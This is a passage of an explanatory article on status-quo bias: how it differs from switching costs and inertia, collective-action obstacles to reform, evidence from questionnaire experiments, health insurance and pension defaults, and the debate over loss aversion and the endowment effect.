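# Status-quo bias and the slow adoption of large beneficial changes in stable times

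## What is status-quo bias, and when does it delay a beneficial change?

Status-quo bias is the tendency to favor an option because it is already in place, beyond what its merits and the expense and effort of switching would justify. Economists study it in personal decisions such as the choice of an insurance plan or a pension fund. The term is also used in discussions of why voters reject reforms, why companies keep outdated methods, and why countries keep arrangements that few people would choose if they were starting afresh. Some of this persistence occurs for other reasons, either because changing takes real expense and effort or because people who would each welcome a change don't have enough reason to bring it about themselves.

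The status quo is the arrangement now in place, or the outcome that follows if nobody acts. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, describe it, for a single decision-maker, as doing nothing or sticking with a current or previous decision. The status quo can depend on how the options are described. In an example from Nebel (2015), *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Coca-Cola replaced its formula in 1985, so customers who kept buying the drink stayed with the status quo if it is described by brand, but not if it is described by taste.

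A default is the option a person receives by making no choice. It usually continues the existing arrangement, but not always. On California's public health insurance exchange, according to *Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market*, a returning household's default is last year's plan if the insurer still offers it. If the insurer has dropped the plan, the default is that insurer's cheapest plan in the same coverage tier. If the insurer has left the area, the default is the cheapest plan in that tier from any insurer, which the household never chose and may never have heard of.

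### Why staying put does not prove bias

Inertia is the observed persistence of a choice or practice, whatever its cause. A switching cost is the money, time, effort or risk it takes to move from one option to another. Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the examples of closing an account at one bank to open one at another, and spending hours learning new software. He says switching costs arise whenever a customer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one.

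Inertia is thus something an observer sees, and a switching cost is one possible reason for it. Researchers do not always distinguish between the two terms. Handel's (2011) working paper was titled *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, and the published version replaced "switching costs" with "inertia".

The difference matters even in ordinary decisions such as renewing health insurance. Suppose a household's plan renews automatically each January, and the household stays with it even though a rival plan with equal benefits would save it $400 over the coming year. The California study distinguishes three possible reasons: the household wants to keep its present doctors, it wants to avoid the hassle of moving, or it never looked at the alternatives. If one member is halfway through a course of treatment and the family would pay $500 to keep the same doctor, staying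 is the right decision. Now suppose a second family has the same two plans on offer, but its doctors accept both, and switching would take an hour of paperwork, worth perhaps $50 of its time. If that family also stays, its renewal looks the same in the insurer's records, but it is $350 worse off.

Let *G* be the gain from switching and *c* the true switching cost. An unbiased person switches when *G* is greater than *c*. Samuelson and Zeckhauser observe that status-quo bias works like an extra switching cost, *b*, that decision-makers perceive but would not actually bear. A biased person therefore switches only when *G* is greater than *c* + *b*.

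Bias therefore changes the outcome only when the gain lies between *c* and *c* + *b*. With *G* at $400 and *c* at $50, as in the case described, an extra perceived cost of $350 or more would keep the second family in its plan. The family might well have switched despite its bias if the rival plan had saved it $5,000, while a saving of $20 would have been less than *c*, so nobody should have switched. Someone who sees only that a family renewed can infer that *G* was no greater than *c* + *b*, but not that the family was biased, because an unbiased family with a large *c* would also have renewed.

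Inattention makes bias harder to identify, because comparing plans takes an evening and the family must do it before knowing whether it could save anything. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that whether to analyse a decision is itself a decision. It can be sensible to work through the options once and then keep the result until circumstances change. Nebel describes cycling the same route each day for this reason. A better route may exist, but looking for it every morning would take more thought than it was worth. So a failure to look doesn't prove bias either, and much depends on what the person could reasonably have expected to find.

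Writers also disagree about whether the word "bias" already implies a mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status-quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference" for an option because it preserves the status quo. Nebel defines it as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and argues that such a preference is sometimes fully rational. The definition at the head of this section falls between these two. Under it, a preference for the status quo is biased only if it is stronger than merits and switching costs would justify, but people can still dispute what counts as a merit. For example, someone who has grown fond of an old house has, on most views, a reason to stay in it that a stranger comparing floor plans would miss.

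### Large beneficial changes and stable conditions

A change is beneficial when its total gains exceed its total losses, counted over everyone it affects, and a large beneficial change is one whose gains are well above its losses. Bostrom and Ord use the same comparison for the overall consequences of departing from the status quo. Some people can lose from a beneficial change, and it may or may not be fair, since the totals don't show who bears the losses or whether anyone compensates them.

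Switching costs count as losses, so some changes that look attractive when one compares only the old and new arrangements are not beneficial overall. As Nebel remarks, the United States might be better off with metric units, yet the cost of converting might outweigh the benefit. If it did, the country could keep the worse system without passing up a beneficial change. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who study status-quo bias, list the American units under transition costs, together with the typewriter keyboard and the survival of hundreds of separate languages. The persistence of an inferior arrangement therefore does not by itself show that a beneficial change was missed.

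A reform whose total gains clearly exceed its losses may still give hardly anyone a reason to push for it. Suppose a reform would save each of ten million households $20 a year and cost each of 2,000 business owners $25,000 a year. The gains total $200 million a year and the losses $50 million. But saving $20 would not justify spending an afternoon learning about the reform, while each owner has good reason to hire a lawyer. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, describe this imbalance as one of the usual explanations in political economy for why governments fail to adopt efficient policies.

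Large groups also face a difficulty because each member receives only a small share of the benefit. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an entry in the New Palgrave economics dictionary, considers a group of identical members with a common interest. A member who acts alone for the group receives a tenth of the benefit if there are ten members and a millionth if there are a million. Let *T* be the total benefit of one person's effort, *n* the number of members and *k* the cost to that person. Someone who counts only personal gain will act when *T*/*n* is greater than *k*. In a group of a million, a member who spends $100 to produce $1 million for the group gets back $1 and ends up $99 poorer, even though the total benefit is ten thousand times the cost.

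That person would also receive the dollar if somebody else did the work, so they can free ride. Free riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to work or pay for it. Clean air is the standard example. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, everyone gains if each driver pays a bit extra for a less polluting car.

Stable conditions are times without an acute failure, a deadline or an outside shock that makes the harm of the present arrangement obvious. Conditions can be stable even when an arrangement does a great deal of harm, as long as the harm is steady and familiar. Nothing alerts a family that it is overpaying for insurance, whereas a family whose insurer leaves the market gets a letter and has a reason to look at other options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser make a related observation about their own experiments, which always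 presented subjects with an alternative to the status quo. In ordinary life, a person must first recognise that there is a decision to make, and often that never happens.

Calm periods remove prompts to change, but they may also leave people with more time and money for improvements. Change is therefore not necessarily slower in calm periods, and evidence is needed to determine which effect is larger.

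### Four levels at which a change can stall

The simplest case is a single person or household, like the family with its insurance, that makes the decision, bears the expense and effort of switching, and gets the benefit. If a change would clearly benefit them and they still do not make it, the reason must be how they perceive, weigh or attend to the options, and bias is a plausible explanation.

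When many people must act together, free riding can stop them, and so can a coordination failure, in which all would gain by moving together but nobody gains by moving alone. Klemperer describes how this happens with products that become more useful as more people use them. Each buyer may expect the others to choose the worse product, perhaps only because its maker succeeded in the past, and so choose it too, which is the correct choice given that expectation.

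A vote decides for everyone at once, so people don't each have to move separately, but obstacles remain. Voters concerned with how they themselves will fare may oppose a reform that would raise total income. Fernandez and Rodrik show that uncertainty about who will gain and who will lose can turn a majority against a reform that most people would support once it was in force. They call this a status-quo bias too, but it is a bias in the result of the vote rather than an error by the voters, who are rational and indifferent to risk in their model.

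Organisations form a fourth level. A hospital, a ministry or a manufacturing firm does most of its work through routines, which it repeats without deciding on them afresh each time. Replacing a routine with a better method takes authority, training and the cooperation of several departments. The employee who sees the improvement may have no power to order it, and the manager who does may have to deal with the disruption but get little of the credit. Structural inertia means that an organisation's core features change slowly relative to its surroundings.

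A society can fail to make a beneficial change even when none of its members is biased toward the status quo. Suppose each of a town's 50,000 households would save $60 a year if the council renegotiated its refuse collection contract. The council will act only on a detailed proposal, which would take $2,000 worth of somebody's time to prepare. Even if every resident understands this and has no attachment to the old contract, the town still forgoes $3 million a year, because whoever did the $2,000 of work would personally save only $60 a year.

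A change that succeeds at one level can still stall at the next. A volunteer may write the proposal and the voters may approve it, but the waste department may then go on much as before. Status-quo bias can delay the change only when it affects people who influence the result, and bias in the one official who must sign the new contract can hold up the whole change.

The remedy also depends on the level. Showing the overpaying family what it loses each year may be enough to make it switch. The residents, however, had already worked out correctly what they would gain from writing the proposal, and showing them what they lose would not change that gain.

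### Where the ideas came from

The economist Richard Thaler described a closely related pattern in 1980 and called it the "endowment effect". In 1988, Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave status-quo bias its present name and presented evidence for it from questionnaire experiments and records of real choices. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a later replication, credits their article with the first experimental demonstration of the bias.

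The political-economy line of research is much older. Olson traces it to Adam Smith, who noticed in 1776 that merchants in a town combine easily to advance their interests, while country people, scattered over long distances, cannot. Economists then largely neglected the subject. In 1896 Knut Wicksell set out the nature of public goods, whose benefits nobody can be excluded from, and Paul Samuelson's articles of the 1950s made the idea familiar in English. Olson applied it to groups of every kind in 1965, disputing the common assumption that people with a shared interest tend to act on it. Fernandez and Rodrik added their argument about uncertain voters in 1991 and distinguished it from bias in individual decisions.

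Organisational researchers first studied resistance to change among workers. In 1948 Lester Coch and John French used research at the Harwood Manufacturing Company to investigate why people resist changes so strongly. Michael Hannan and John Freeman extended the question to whole organisations in 1977 and 1984 with their theory of structural inertia. Samuelson and Zeckhauser linked status-quo bias to the evolutionary economics of Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in which firms search for better methods and the more profitable firms survive. They suggested that status-quo effects might impede that search and keep an industry from ever settling on its most profitable methods.

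## How strongly do individuals favour the option already in place?

To measure status-quo bias, a researcher has to know what people would choose if none of the options were already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found this out by wording each problem on their questionnaire in more than one way. In an investment problem, some students read that they had inherited a sum of money and could put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury securities or municipal bonds. Others read that they had inherited a portfolio, much of it already in the moderate-risk company, and could leave it there or move it at negligible cost. Further versions made each of the other investments the existing one, and all versions offered the same options with the same returns.

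The 486 students came from classes at Boston University and Harvard, and more than three-quarters were in the first year of an MBA. They had 20 to 25 minutes, received no payment and lost nothing by choosing badly. Each student saw only one version of a problem, so the comparison is between groups of students and not between one student's answers. Besides the investment, the problems with a fixed list of options concerned a highway-safety budget, a company's bid, an academic's choice of job, a prison and the colour of a car. Each list had two, three or four options. These are some of the results when there were two:

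| Option (and its rival) | Chosen as the status quo | Chosen under neutral wording | Chosen as the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast job (East Coast job) | 79% | 26% | 20% |
| High-risk shares (moderate-risk shares) | 56% | 40% | 37% |
| Bid of $115,000 (bid of $125,000) | 95% | 86% | 72% |
| Tan car (white car) | 40% | 56% | 52% |
| White car (tan car) | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The West Coast job shows the largest effect. About a quarter of students preferred it when both jobs were new offers, but nearly four-fifths kept it when they already held it. Across all the versions, 46 of the 66 options were most popular as the status quo, less popular under neutral wording, and least popular as the alternative.

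The other 20 did not. Students were less likely to choose tan for their car when it was the assigned colour than when no colour was assigned, and they chose both tan and white more often as the alternative than as the status quo. With three investments on offer, 38% of students who already owned the moderate-risk shares kept them, while 44% of those who owned something else switched to them. Many of these percentages come from groups of about 20 students, so a single result for or against the bias is weak evidence.

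### The size of the effect

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the results and fitted a simple rule to them. Let *N* be the share of people who choose an option under neutral wording. Then:

- share choosing it as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × *N*
- share choosing it as an alternative = 0.83 × *N*

These are the shares we would see if 17 people in every 100 chose the status quo whatever it was, and the other 83 chose as they would have anyway. This only illustrates the rule, since the experiment could not show whether a few students had a strong bias or many had a weak one.

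If two options are equally popular under neutral wording, *N* is 0.5 for each. Making one of them the status quo raises its share to 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or 58.5%, and lowers the other's to 41.5%. An option that 40% of people would choose under neutral wording gets a narrow majority, 50.2%, when it is the status quo.

With four equally popular options, *N* is 0.25. The status quo gets 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.25, or about 38%, and each of the other three gets about 21%. The status quo has nearly twice the support of any rival, whereas with two options it led by 58.5 to 41.5. Both calculations use the same rule, and when Samuelson and Zeckhauser checked, they found no sign that it changed with the number of options. A longer list makes the advantage look bigger because each option starts with a smaller share.

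The rule also implies that being the status quo raises an option's share by 0.17 × (1 − *N*), so unpopular options benefit most. An option that 10% of people would choose anyway gains about 15 percentage points, and one that 90% would choose gains less than two.

Another problem measured how much an existing arrangement influences a decision when people can choose any amount. Students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and the farmers around it. They read how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought, and only this figure differed between versions. When it was 100,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot), the students gave the town 153,000 on average. When it was 200,000 they gave 183,000, and when it was 300,000 they gave 200,000. Raising the old allocation by 200,000 acre-feet therefore raised the new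 one by 47,000, a little under a quarter as much. Some of this effect may have been sensible, because a predecessor's decision could be a clue to what the town needs.

Students also considered moving a consulting firm's offices. One group's firm occupied an older building, and they named the extra rent they would pay for a newer, better-located one. Another group's firm already occupied the newer building, and they named the rent cut they would need to move to the older one. The new landlord covered moving costs in both cases. Measured on the same base, the newer building's advantage was worth 10.1% of the rent to students who did not have it and 22.4% to students who did.

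In all these problems the researchers decided what the status quo was. To see whether people also stick to their own earlier choices, Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to lease aircraft for a regional airline for two years running, with no charge for changing the fleet in between. When the first year's forecast was good, 87% leased a large fleet. When a good forecast came in the second year, after a bad one, only 66% did. When the forecast was bad, 62% leased a large fleet if it came in the first year, and 79% if it came in the second, after a good one. But this was the last of four versions, and they had designed it to give the cleanest possible evidence. Of the earlier three, one also showed a clear effect, one a weak effect, and one a slight difference in the opposite direction.

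### Repeating the experiment

The original experiment had so few students in each group that it could easily have missed real effects or exaggerated them. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that the experiment's tests had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They registered their plans in advance and repeated four of the problems online with American participants, 311 in one round and 316 in another a year later. They used only the versions with four options, and participants had to answer questions about the scenario correctly before they could see the choices.

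The bias appeared again in the problems about the highway budget, the investment and the academic jobs. It was strongest in the budget problem, where in the first round the odds of choosing any split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current one as when it was an alternative. Most of the investment and job results also showed a preference for the current option, although several of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

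The replication did not reproduce the car-colour result. In the original four-option version, people chose each of the four colours significantly more often when it was the status quo than when it was an alternative. The first round of the replication found this effect for none of the colours. The second round found it for red and tan, but people chose silver more often when it was an alternative.

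Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Most people know which colours they like, and changing the order takes one call to the dealer, with no doubt about the result. Someone dividing a safety budget has much less basis for choosing and may assume that other people have already examined the current split. They could not test these explanations with their data, but the first, that people know which colours they like, fits Samuelson and Zeckhauser's finding that the bias was weaker when people had a stronger preference. The replication also tested only the effect of wording, because none of the participants had chosen the status quo or lived with it.

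### What people do with their own money

Researchers can reword a laboratory question so that no option is the status quo, but they cannot do this with real-life choices. Samuelson and Zeckhauser instead compared people who had just joined a scheme, and so had no existing option to keep, with people of the same age who had joined years before.

They applied this to Harvard employees' choice of health plan. In 1980, 62% of members belonged to Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a traditional insurer. By 1986 the university offered eight plans to 9,185 members, and 30.4% were with Blue Cross. Much of the change came from new employees. Among members aged 32 to 41, 12.4% of those who had joined in 1985 or 1986 chose Blue Cross, compared with 33.0% of those who had joined before 1980. For those aged 52 to 61, the shares were 24.7% and 50.0%. Fewer than 4% of members changed plans in a typical year. About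 ten times as many would have had to switch for the longer-standing members' choices to resemble the newcomers'.

One exception was a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan, introduced in 1985, which left patients to pay more of their own bills but still let them choose their doctors. In its first year 466 members moved to it from the standard Blue Cross plan, and eventually old and new members were about equally likely to have it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser think the familiar name made the move easier. Members may equally have been willing to switch as long as they could keep their doctors. In that case, some of the loyalty to Blue Cross reflected a real drawback of switching.

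The pension records are weaker evidence of bias. American academics with a TIAA-CREF pension divided their contributions between a fund mainly of bonds and loans (TIAA) and a fund of shares (CREF). They could change the division of future contributions every year for free. In a 1986 survey, only 28% had ever done so, although members had belonged for an average of 12 years. Just one in three thought their original division had been an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess.

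Yet new members divided their money in much the same way as existing ones. The gap was widest among those aged 60 and over, where 38% of new members put everything into the bond fund, against 33% of existing members. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest that some older members had kept a plan suited to a longer horizon. In most age groups, though, newcomers' preferences had hardly changed over the years, so members who never reconsidered their choice would look much like members who had reconsidered and kept it. We therefore cannot tell from the records how much of the members' considerable inertia was bias.

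Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, surveyed California households about the reliability of their electricity. Some had frequent power cuts and others had few. Both groups were offered combinations of better or worse service at higher or lower prices, including what they already had. About 1,500 consumers took part, according to Xiao and colleagues, and around 60% put their present service first, whether it was reliable or not. Differences in taste seem unlikely to explain why both groups preferred what they had, although households used to power cuts may have adapted, for example by buying lamps. Respondents were judging a service they used, but their answers did not affect their bills.

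Xiao and colleagues report a 1993 study by Johnson and colleagues of car insurance choices in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, where drivers had money at stake. Pennsylvania drivers started with a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for a lower premium, and 75% kept the full right. New Jersey drivers started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, but only 20% bought it. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but their preferences would have to differ greatly to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

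Handel studied health insurance at a large American firm and estimated that the average employee behaved as if switching plans cost about $2,000. The firm had replaced its health plans and made every employee choose again. In later years, employees kept their plan unless they chose another, even though prices had changed considerably. New recruits, who had no plan to keep, chose differently from similar colleagues who had joined earlier. Some employees stayed in a plan that had become worse for them than another one, no matter how much medical care they needed. The plans compared used the same doctors, so loyalty to a doctor can't explain the estimate, but it still combines hassle, inattention and bias.

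### Automatic pension enrolment

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from the 401(k), an American workplace pension to which employees contribute part of their pay, often with a matching contribution from their employer. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its default in April 1998. Until then, employees had to sign up to save. The company automatically enrolled everyone hired after that date, at 3% of pay in a low-risk money market fund, unless they opted out.

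After 3 to 15 months at the company, 37% of employees hired in the year before the change were saving, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it. The company had also abolished a one-year wait before employees could join the savings plan, but Madrian and Shea found that this made almost no difference to participation.

Automatic enrolment also narrowed the gaps between employees. Before the change, participation ranged from 13% in the lowest pay group to 68% in the highest, and afterwards from 80% to 95%. Madrian and Shea estimated that participation across the whole company would eventually rise by 25 percentage points. They compare this with Papke's 1995 estimate that participation was about 10 points higher at firms that paid a 50% match than at firms that paid none. That difference disappeared once Papke allowed for other differences between employers.

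Under automatic enrolment, 76% of new participants were still contributing the company's default of 3% of pay, a rate that only about one in ten earlier participants had picked. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Much of that fall came from adding people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but Madrian and Shea calculated that about 12% of all new employees were contributing 3% when they would otherwise have joined anyway and chosen another rate. A rough estimate, multiplying participation by the average contribution, is that saving per employee rose from about 2.7% of pay to about 3.8%, a much smaller proportional increase than the rise in participation.

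Those figures cover little more than a year. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees for up to five years at nine firms that introduced automatic features between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant saving rate that would have produced the same pension pot, after subtracting withdrawals and any employer contributions the person lost by leaving. They assumed people would behave the same way in every later job.

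At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, saving rose by an average of 0.6% of income, or $300 a year for someone earning $50,000. Two other firms already had automatic enrolment and added automatic escalation, which raises the contribution each year unless the employee refuses. This raised saving by 0.2% of income. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* gives 0.3%, the figure from an earlier version of the study. The average gain across all nine firms was 0.6%. A projection based on the first year alone, assuming that 85% of employees would accept escalation, would have given 2.6%.

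Several things shrank the effect:

- **Catching up.** Employees who had to sign up for themselves often did so later. In NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, a chart shows participation among such workers climbing from about 25% in their first month to 80% by the twentieth.
- **Opting out.** In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase. By the third, 29% did.
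- **Changing jobs.** Between 43% and 90% of employees had left their firm within five years. Some left before automatic enrolment took effect. Others left before they had earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions.
- **Withdrawals.** Employees took out 42% of the money in their accounts when they left. If a balance was under $1,000, the employer could close the account and send a cheque without asking, and nearly all of these small balances left the pension system.

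The late sign-ups and refusals are more informative about status-quo bias than the lost contributions and closed accounts. Someone who loses the employer's contributions by changing jobs has not overcome any inertia, and a worker whose former employer closes the account may have done nothing. The sign-ups and refusals show that many people who put off a decision for months do eventually make it, and that most employees in these plans would not let their contributions rise year after year. The sample is small, however, and employees at plans run by the investment company Vanguard accept escalation more often, about 60% of the time. When Choi and colleagues used Vanguard's rates instead, the estimated gain from adding escalation rose to 0.9% of income.

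Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, found similar results using more than 100 American plans and a representative survey panel in Britain. Automatic enrolment raised average saving substantially after 12 months but only modestly after 36, though saving remained much more equal across workers. Choukhmane's model of lifetime saving reproduces this pattern with a switching cost of only about $250.

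That is far below Handel's $2,000, and Choi and colleagues give a reason for the low figure in their account of an earlier version of the model. New employees often lose little by waiting, since they may leave before they have earned the right to keep the employer's contribution. When people gain so little by acting now, a minor inconvenience can put them off. A fairly weak attachment to the default can therefore produce a 49-point jump in participation.

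Some people stay with a default that suits them badly. Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, studied a plan in which the employer matched only contributions above 12%, so 12% was probably a poor choice. Employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less on average than the pattern among their colleagues would predict.

### Defaults in general

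Beyond pensions, a 2019 meta-analysis of defaults by Jachimowicz and colleagues found a large effect on average, as Choi and colleagues report. Such an average can be too high if studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. In 2022, DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, had smaller effects in trials by government teams than in studies published in academic journals. They attributed 60–70% of the gap to publication bias.

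They left out nudges that change a default, so their correction can't be applied directly to Jachimowicz and colleagues' average. The pension results are less exposed to the problem because they come from the records of whole workforces and the difference in early participation is very large. But that difference measures how many people had joined after a few months, not the lasting effect on what people save.

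### From private choices to collective ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people deciding for themselves or their households. The water, prison and highway problems put students in the place of public officials, but each student decided alone, with no colleagues to persuade and no voters to answer to. The closest thing to a real collective decision in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's article is an anecdote about a small West German town that the government had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of possible layouts, and the townspeople picked one very like the winding streets they already had. Their choice may have come from bias or from love of their old town.

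Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, where people have lived with a choice, defended it to others and often work in organisations that favour it. But their rule gives a reason to expect less of it when a change is clearly better. If 95% of people would choose a reform and 5% the present arrangement when neither is presented as the status quo, the rule still gives the reform 79% support once the present arrangement is. On those numbers, the bias could decide a close vote but not by itself defeat a reform that almost everyone would otherwise want. However, the rule was fitted to students' unpaid answers, which did not cover this kind of decision. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated it with an election between an incumbent and a challenger, but said they meant this as a metaphor, not an explanation of election results.

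## Why do individuals stay with what they have?

Economists and psychologists have proposed several causes of status-quo bias, and more than one can apply to the same decision. Take someone who has kept her savings at the same bank for fifteen years even though a rival pays more interest. She may dislike giving up the branch near her office, expect to blame herself if the new bank turns out to be worse, keep putting off the forms, or know too little about the rival to compare the two. Any of these would keep her from switching, but a deadline would help only if the problem is putting off the forms, not if she dislikes giving up the branch.

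### Loss aversion and the endowment effect

The cause economists cite most often is loss aversion, giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, the state they treat as neutral, which is often what they have now. Researchers write the weight on losses as λ (lambda), a multiplier that is 1 for someone who treats gains and losses alike and above 1 for someone who is loss-averse.

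Suppose an employee can give up a short commute, worth 10 units to her, for a better office, worth 15. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), the exchange feels like 15 − 2 × 10, or −5, and she refuses it. A colleague with the same tastes who has the better office also refuses to trade it for the short commute, because that exchange feels like 10 − 2 × 15, or −20. Both would have picked the office if they had started with neither.

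A loss-averse person gives up something worth *L* for something worth *G* only if *G* is greater than λ × *L*. The employee would accept the office if her λ were below 1.5. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, at which she would refuse. Two earlier meta-analyses, which Healthcare Economist (2024) compares with this one, gave lower figures. One covered 17 studies of gambles for money and gave 1.31, at which she would accept. The other covered 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and gave 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model.

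The best-known experiments on loss aversion without gambling used coffee mugs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran markets with 44 students at Cornell University. The students first traded tokens redeemable for cash at a value that varied by student. Standard theory predicted 11 trades in each round, and the students made 12, 11 and 10, so they evidently understood the procedure and had no trouble trading.

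The experimenters then gave every second student a mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore. They ignored who liked mugs, so about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than about $2.25 to $2.75. This tendency to ask more to give up a thing than one would pay to get it is called the endowment effect.

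These markets could not show whether owners were reluctant to sell or buyers were reluctant to spend. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment with 77 Simon Fraser University students that separates the two. Sellers had a mug and named the lowest price they would take for it. Buyers named the highest price they would pay. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would leave with either a mug or cash. Yet the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from reluctance to part with the mug.

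Owning something does not seem to make people like it more. In a study by Loewenstein and Kahneman, 56% of students who had received a pen preferred it to two chocolate bars, compared with 24% of students who had not, but the owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did. Kahneman and colleagues take this to mean that ownership mainly adds the pain of giving the thing up. They do not expect the effect in ordinary commerce, because a shopkeeper who makes a sale is not giving up something she meant to use.

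Loss aversion should also affect the choices of people who cannot keep what they have. Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects to imagine that a training post was ending and that they had to choose between two jobs, one with a short commute but little company, the other more sociable but an hour away. When the old post had been very close to home and isolated, 70% chose the job with the short commute. When it had been far away and very sociable, 33% did. In both cases, most subjects avoided the job that gave up more of what had been good about their old post. A tendency to do nothing can't explain the difference, because neither job was the status quo.

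### Is it really loss aversion?

The main critic of this explanation is David Gal, who ran a mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003. He got the usual result, but he told Undark (*Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, 2021) that most of his subjects "just didn't really care very much" about the mugs. He began to suspect that they kept the mugs out of inertia.

Gal (2006) argues in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that the choices economists explain by loss aversion nearly always pit a loss against a gain and, at the same time, the status quo against a change. A tendency to stay put unless there is a reason to move would produce the same behaviour. Gal asked people to imagine owning a quarter from the Denver mint and being able to swap it, with hardly any effort, for one from Philadelphia, or the other way round. About 85% kept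 their coin, and it is hard to believe they did so because they feared losing it. But they also gave up nothing by keeping it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same tendency would make anyone refuse a large gain.

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) extended the criticism and asked why social scientists still believed in loss aversion despite contrary evidence. They proposed studying when losses have more impact than gains. They based part of their case on experiments in which owners had to pay to keep an item, so both owners and buyers had to act.

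Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz replied in the same journal. According to the blog beoutlines (2019), they agreed that loss aversion is less universal and less firmly established than most people assume, but did not accept that the experiments on paying to keep a thing had shown an endowment effect without loss aversion. They also thought Gal and Rucker had played down some of the strongest evidence, that people turn down risky bets with very favourable average payoffs. Mrkva and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had found loss aversion in five separate samples.

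Newer work has changed the dispute by measuring λ person by person. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that a loss-averse person should refuse. Only 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh accepted, compared with 60% of a representative sample of American adults. When asked for a forecast, 87 experts had predicted about 30% for both groups. Across three representative samples, roughly half of adults gave losses less weight than gains, meaning their λ was below 1. Most of the same population turned down a favourable bet with no possible loss, so a general liking for gambling does not explain the result. The older, higher estimates of λ may be partly due to the heavy use of students, and partly to studies that never offered an unfavourable bet, which is needed to detect people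 with a λ below 1.

If loss aversion causes the endowment effect, people who are more loss-averse should show a larger one. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) tested this with 4,000 American adults in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, using lottery tickets so that they could measure both the effect and loss aversion in money. In every subgroup they examined, people asked more for a ticket than they would pay for one. But the gap between a person's two prices was almost unrelated to that person's aversion to losing money in a bet. Dean and Ortoleva, however, found a link among students, and Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann found one among German adults trading a physical object. Chapman and colleagues' data showed a hint of a link among people with very high scores on an intelligence test, which might explain the result with students.

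The best recent support for the older theory comes from Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. They first gave 1,024 people in Bonn an object, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and estimated each person's λ from how much they preferred it to an alternative. About three-quarters were loss-averse. Everyone then received a different object and could swap it. Some knew they had a 50% chance of having to swap regardless of their choice. If the reference point is what people expect to have, a loss-averse person who already half expects to lose the object should be more willing to swap it, and someone who gives gains more weight should be less willing. Both groups behaved this way. In a second experiment, 500 students in San Diego chose how much work to do for pay. The loss-averse students again responded more strongly, but the others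 did not show the opposite response that the theory predicts.

Loss aversion measured with one pair of objects predicted how people behaved with another pair, but loss aversion measured from bets did not predict what the San Diego students did at work. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that a person's attitude to losses may depend on what kind of thing is at stake. That could reconcile their results with some of the studies that found no link, though not easily with the lottery-ticket study, where everything was in money. Their finding about expectations also suggests that a household that has known for a year that its insurer is leaving may no longer think of the old plan as something it is about to lose.

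*The Endowment Effect* (Ericson and Fuster, 2013) reviews studies that question how robust the effect is in the laboratory and how much it matters outside it. On present evidence, many people do resist giving up what they have, and loss aversion is part of the reason for some of them, but it is no longer safe to assume that nearly everyone weighs a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain.

### Regret and harm from acting

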